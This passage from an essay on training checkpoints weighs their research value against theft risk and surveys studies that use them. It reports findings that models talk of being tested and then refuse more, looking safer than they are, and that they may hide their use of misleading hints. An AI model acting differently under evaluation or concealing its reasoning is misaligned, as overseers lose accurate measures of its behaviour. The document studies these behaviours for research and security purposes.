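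The model was predicting the frequent passages better than the comparison groups by step 256, and the rare ones by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, or 7% of the way, it predicted the next token correctly for more than 80% of the memorized text, almost double the comparison groups' rate. The samples are small, and the team couldn't reproduce the exact repetition for 10% to 20% of the passages on the published list they drew from.

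Exact repetition also doesn't prove that a passage was in a model's training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found 1,000 passages that an OLMo model could repeat at step 90,000, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed a significant share of them word for word. The original model repeated more of the passages at step 90,000 than at any other checkpoint because they were chosen at that step. Someone with only that checkpoint would have overestimated how much the model repeats.

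The Pythia result also affects how much a company should value its early checkpoints. A checkpoint from the first few days of a training run is a poor model, but if frontier models memorize as early as Pythia did, a thief might still be able to extract private text from it.

Other studies use checkpoints to find out when abilities appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models of 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 simple tasks, with about 20 checkpoints for each model. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with copying first and multi-step arithmetic among the last. The average correlation between two models' orderings was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. (The paper counts 45 pairs of models, although nine models make only 36.)

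Individual abilities appear at much less regular times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten versions of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. On a task of repeating a number from earlier in the text, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten versions of each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but at different points in training.

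The team found each of these points by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle one of whichever half contained the change, and so on. With 154 checkpoints, this takes about eight tests. They then copied the attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the last one that couldn't. This gave the earlier model most of the missing performance. Each experiment needed the weights from just before and just after the change.

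These models are tiny, and nobody knows whether the randomness carries over to frontier models. If it does, a company can't rely on its previous run to predict when the next one will gain a dangerous ability, and has to test checkpoints during training.

### Tracing an unwanted behaviour to a training stage

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after preference training. The earlier checkpoint almost always refused harmful requests, while the later one complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

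They traced the problem to the training data in three steps:

1. They gave the earlier checkpoint both the old answer and the new answer to the same request, and recorded how its internal activity differed between them.
2. They did the same for the better and worse answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences matched.

Many of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful answer labelled as the better one. Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint. Removing 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, and swapping their labels instead cut it to 1.7%. They needed the earlier checkpoint to discover the behaviour, rank the data and test the remedy.

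The method may not work as well for other behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests of several methods for finding the examples that cause broad behaviours learned in supervised fine-tuning. Removing the examples these methods identified often worked worse than removing examples at random. That experiment restarted training from an OLMo checkpoint, so it needed intermediate weights too.

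In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026), Bharadwaj and Kirk measured how often Olmo 3 remarks in its reasoning that it may be in a test, using checkpoints from every stage of training. Earlier work had found that models refuse harmful requests more often when they make such remarks, which makes them look safer than they are. The researchers gave the checkpoints 444 safety prompts, eight times each. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning mentioned a test. The rate rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning, fell with preference training, and then grew by about half, on average, during reinforcement learning.

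The fine-tuning data explain the first rise, since 21% of the example answers to a set of safety prompts mentioned being tested. The fall is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk point out that such remarks were rarer in the preference data, but a commenter on their post said the preferred answers still contained more of them than the rejected ones, which should have pushed the rate up. Nobody could check the data for the cause of the final rise, because Ai2 hadn't released the text the model produced during reinforcement learning. Checkpoints can show at which stage a behaviour changed, but finding out why usually requires the training data too.

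### What closed laboratories use theirs for

Closed laboratories study the same behaviour in their own models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the card, the model's remarks about being tested increased during training, so Anthropic must have tested the model at several points. OpenAI has published a study of how such reasoning increased in its frontier models, to understand how it arises and how to reduce it.

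Outsiders rarely get to do such work on a closed model. Ai2 writes in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that tracing an ability back through a model's training data has mostly happened inside large laboratories that keep their snapshots private. Ai2 promotes open models, so it has a reason to stress the contrast, but the claim fits what OpenAI and Anthropic publish. An evaluator invited by a company may get more access than an academic, depending on their agreement.

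An evaluator who has only the finished model can measure how often it mentions being tested, but has to trust the company's account of how that changed during training. Some other research doesn't require intermediate checkpoints. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool that finds unexpected behaviours just by sending requests to a model, and another that traces those behaviours to data from the later stages of training. An outside evaluator could use the first tool on a closed model, but the second needs data that closed laboratories don't publish.

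An evaluator could learn a lot without receiving any weights. For example, a company could keep the checkpoint from the end of each training stage and let the evaluator query all of them on the company's own machines. The evaluator could then see at which stage a behaviour appeared.

### The case for keeping more, and for keeping fewer

The main argument for keeping intermediate checkpoints is that nobody knows in advance which ones an investigation will need. Ai2 (2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire looked for unexpected effects of Olmo's preference training. Goodfire found that the training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour no company would have tested for. A more serious behaviour could also go unnoticed until after release, and a company that had deleted its checkpoints couldn't then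 go back to see when in training the behaviour began.

Checkpoints also let other people repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which is how the doubts about the data-filtering method arose. Ai2 adds that sharing checkpoints saves others from repeating expensive work.

But every checkpoint a company keeps is another copy to protect, possibly for years, and someone worried mainly about theft would delete them all. Late checkpoints deserve the most concern because they are nearly as capable as the final model and may lack some of its safety training.

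Research access and security conflict less than they seem to. An archive behind one set of controls is one place thieves can steal from, however many checkpoints it holds, while each download to a researcher's own system adds another. A company that wants to support research should therefore worry less about how many checkpoints it archives than about how researchers work with them.

### What each compromise would still allow

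A company has several ways to support research with fewer or better-protected copies. They differ in which research remains possible:

| Research | A few widely spaced checkpoints | A smaller public model | Saved replies and scores | Researchers' code run on the company's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a behaviour to a training stage | Yes, with one checkpoint per stage | If the small model behaves the same way | If the company tested for it at the time | Yes |
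| Dating an early ability | Only with extra early checkpoints | Often | Roughly | If the company kept the early checkpoints |
| Investigating a behaviour nobody tested for | Partly | If the small model shows it | Rarely | Yes |
| Restarting training with different data | Only from the saved points | Yes | No | If the company provides the GPUs |

Studying slow changes doesn't require many checkpoints. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 evenly spaced checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model, after a test on one model size showed the same overall pattern with these as with the full set. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* used only four Olmo 3 checkpoints, one for each main stage of training, to study when models follow misleading hints and whether they admit it.

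Evenly spaced checkpoints work badly at the start of training, when models change quickly. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the parts of three small models that copy earlier patterns in the text formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. In a 54-day run, the first daily milestone would come at 1.9%, after most of that period. With one milestone every nine days, as in the ledger, the first would come at 17%.

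A better arrangement may be to follow Pythia's schedule, saving many checkpoints early in training and few later on. This also helps security, because the early checkpoints are the weakest models and the least useful to a thief, apart from any private text they have memorized. Ten extra early copies of a model like Llama 3 405B would take up 8.1 TB in 16-bit weights. But abilities can appear suddenly later in training, and the company could then date them only to the nearest milestone checkpoint.

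A laboratory could train a small model with its own methods and publish all of that model's checkpoints as a stand-in for those of its larger models. This takes little compute. The largest Olmicro model took about a week to train on 128 GPUs, roughly a thousandth of the GPU-hours in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, though on newer GPUs. Small models can predict a larger model's average scores well, and a trend fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models came within 0.3 points of the largest one's result.

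Individual abilities are less predictable. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could match a new example to the right label when each label appeared only once in the prompt. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 learned to do this, but the 1-billion-weight version never did, so its checkpoints can't show how the ability develops. A stand-in is least useful for studying abilities that only the largest models have, which are often the ones that worry safety researchers. The laboratory might also object that publishing the checkpoints would reveal its training methods.

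Test results take up far less space than weights. Bharadwaj and Kirk's test produces 3,552 replies per checkpoint, which would take up about 36 MB, assuming 10 KB per reply. Olmo 3's 32 billion weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits each. Saving the full replies is much better than saving only the scores, because researchers can grade the replies again later with a different method.

Replies can still mislead about when a model learned something. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final internal state into a choice of word. At step 1,000, a Pythia model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the team applied the finished model's readout to the same internal state, "are" scored higher. The early model already had the information it needed, but its readout couldn't yet use it. Someone who had saved only the replies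 would have concluded that the model learned this grammar later than it did.

A company could save the readout matrix from every checkpoint along with the replies. The main method of He and colleagues needs only this matrix, which in a large model is at most a few per cent of the weights and can't run on its own. But saved measurements would not let anyone restart training. Ai2 describes researchers who went back to early, middle and late Olmo checkpoints, continued training and inserted new facts every 100 steps or so to see how the model absorbed them.

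A company can also keep its checkpoints where they are and run researchers' code on them through one of the restricted interfaces that RAND describes. This would work for nearly every study in this section, because the results are mostly charts and scores, which fit easily within an egress limit. The company would still have as many checkpoints, but it would not need to export them, and exports accounted for most of the risk in the ledger.

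Some experiments also need the optimizer state. Pythia's public checkpoints don't include it, so Eichin and colleagues had to estimate one of its two running averages and leave out the other. A company that normally drops the optimizer state from its milestones could reasonably keep it for a few of them to make such experiments more exact.

The company would decide who could use the system and which results could leave it, so researchers investigating the company's mistakes would depend on its goodwill. It could reduce this problem by promising in advance to admit independent evaluators and to keep the checkpoints used in any published result for a fixed number of years. If it published each checkpoint's hash with the result, a second team could run its own code on the same system and check that it was using the same files.
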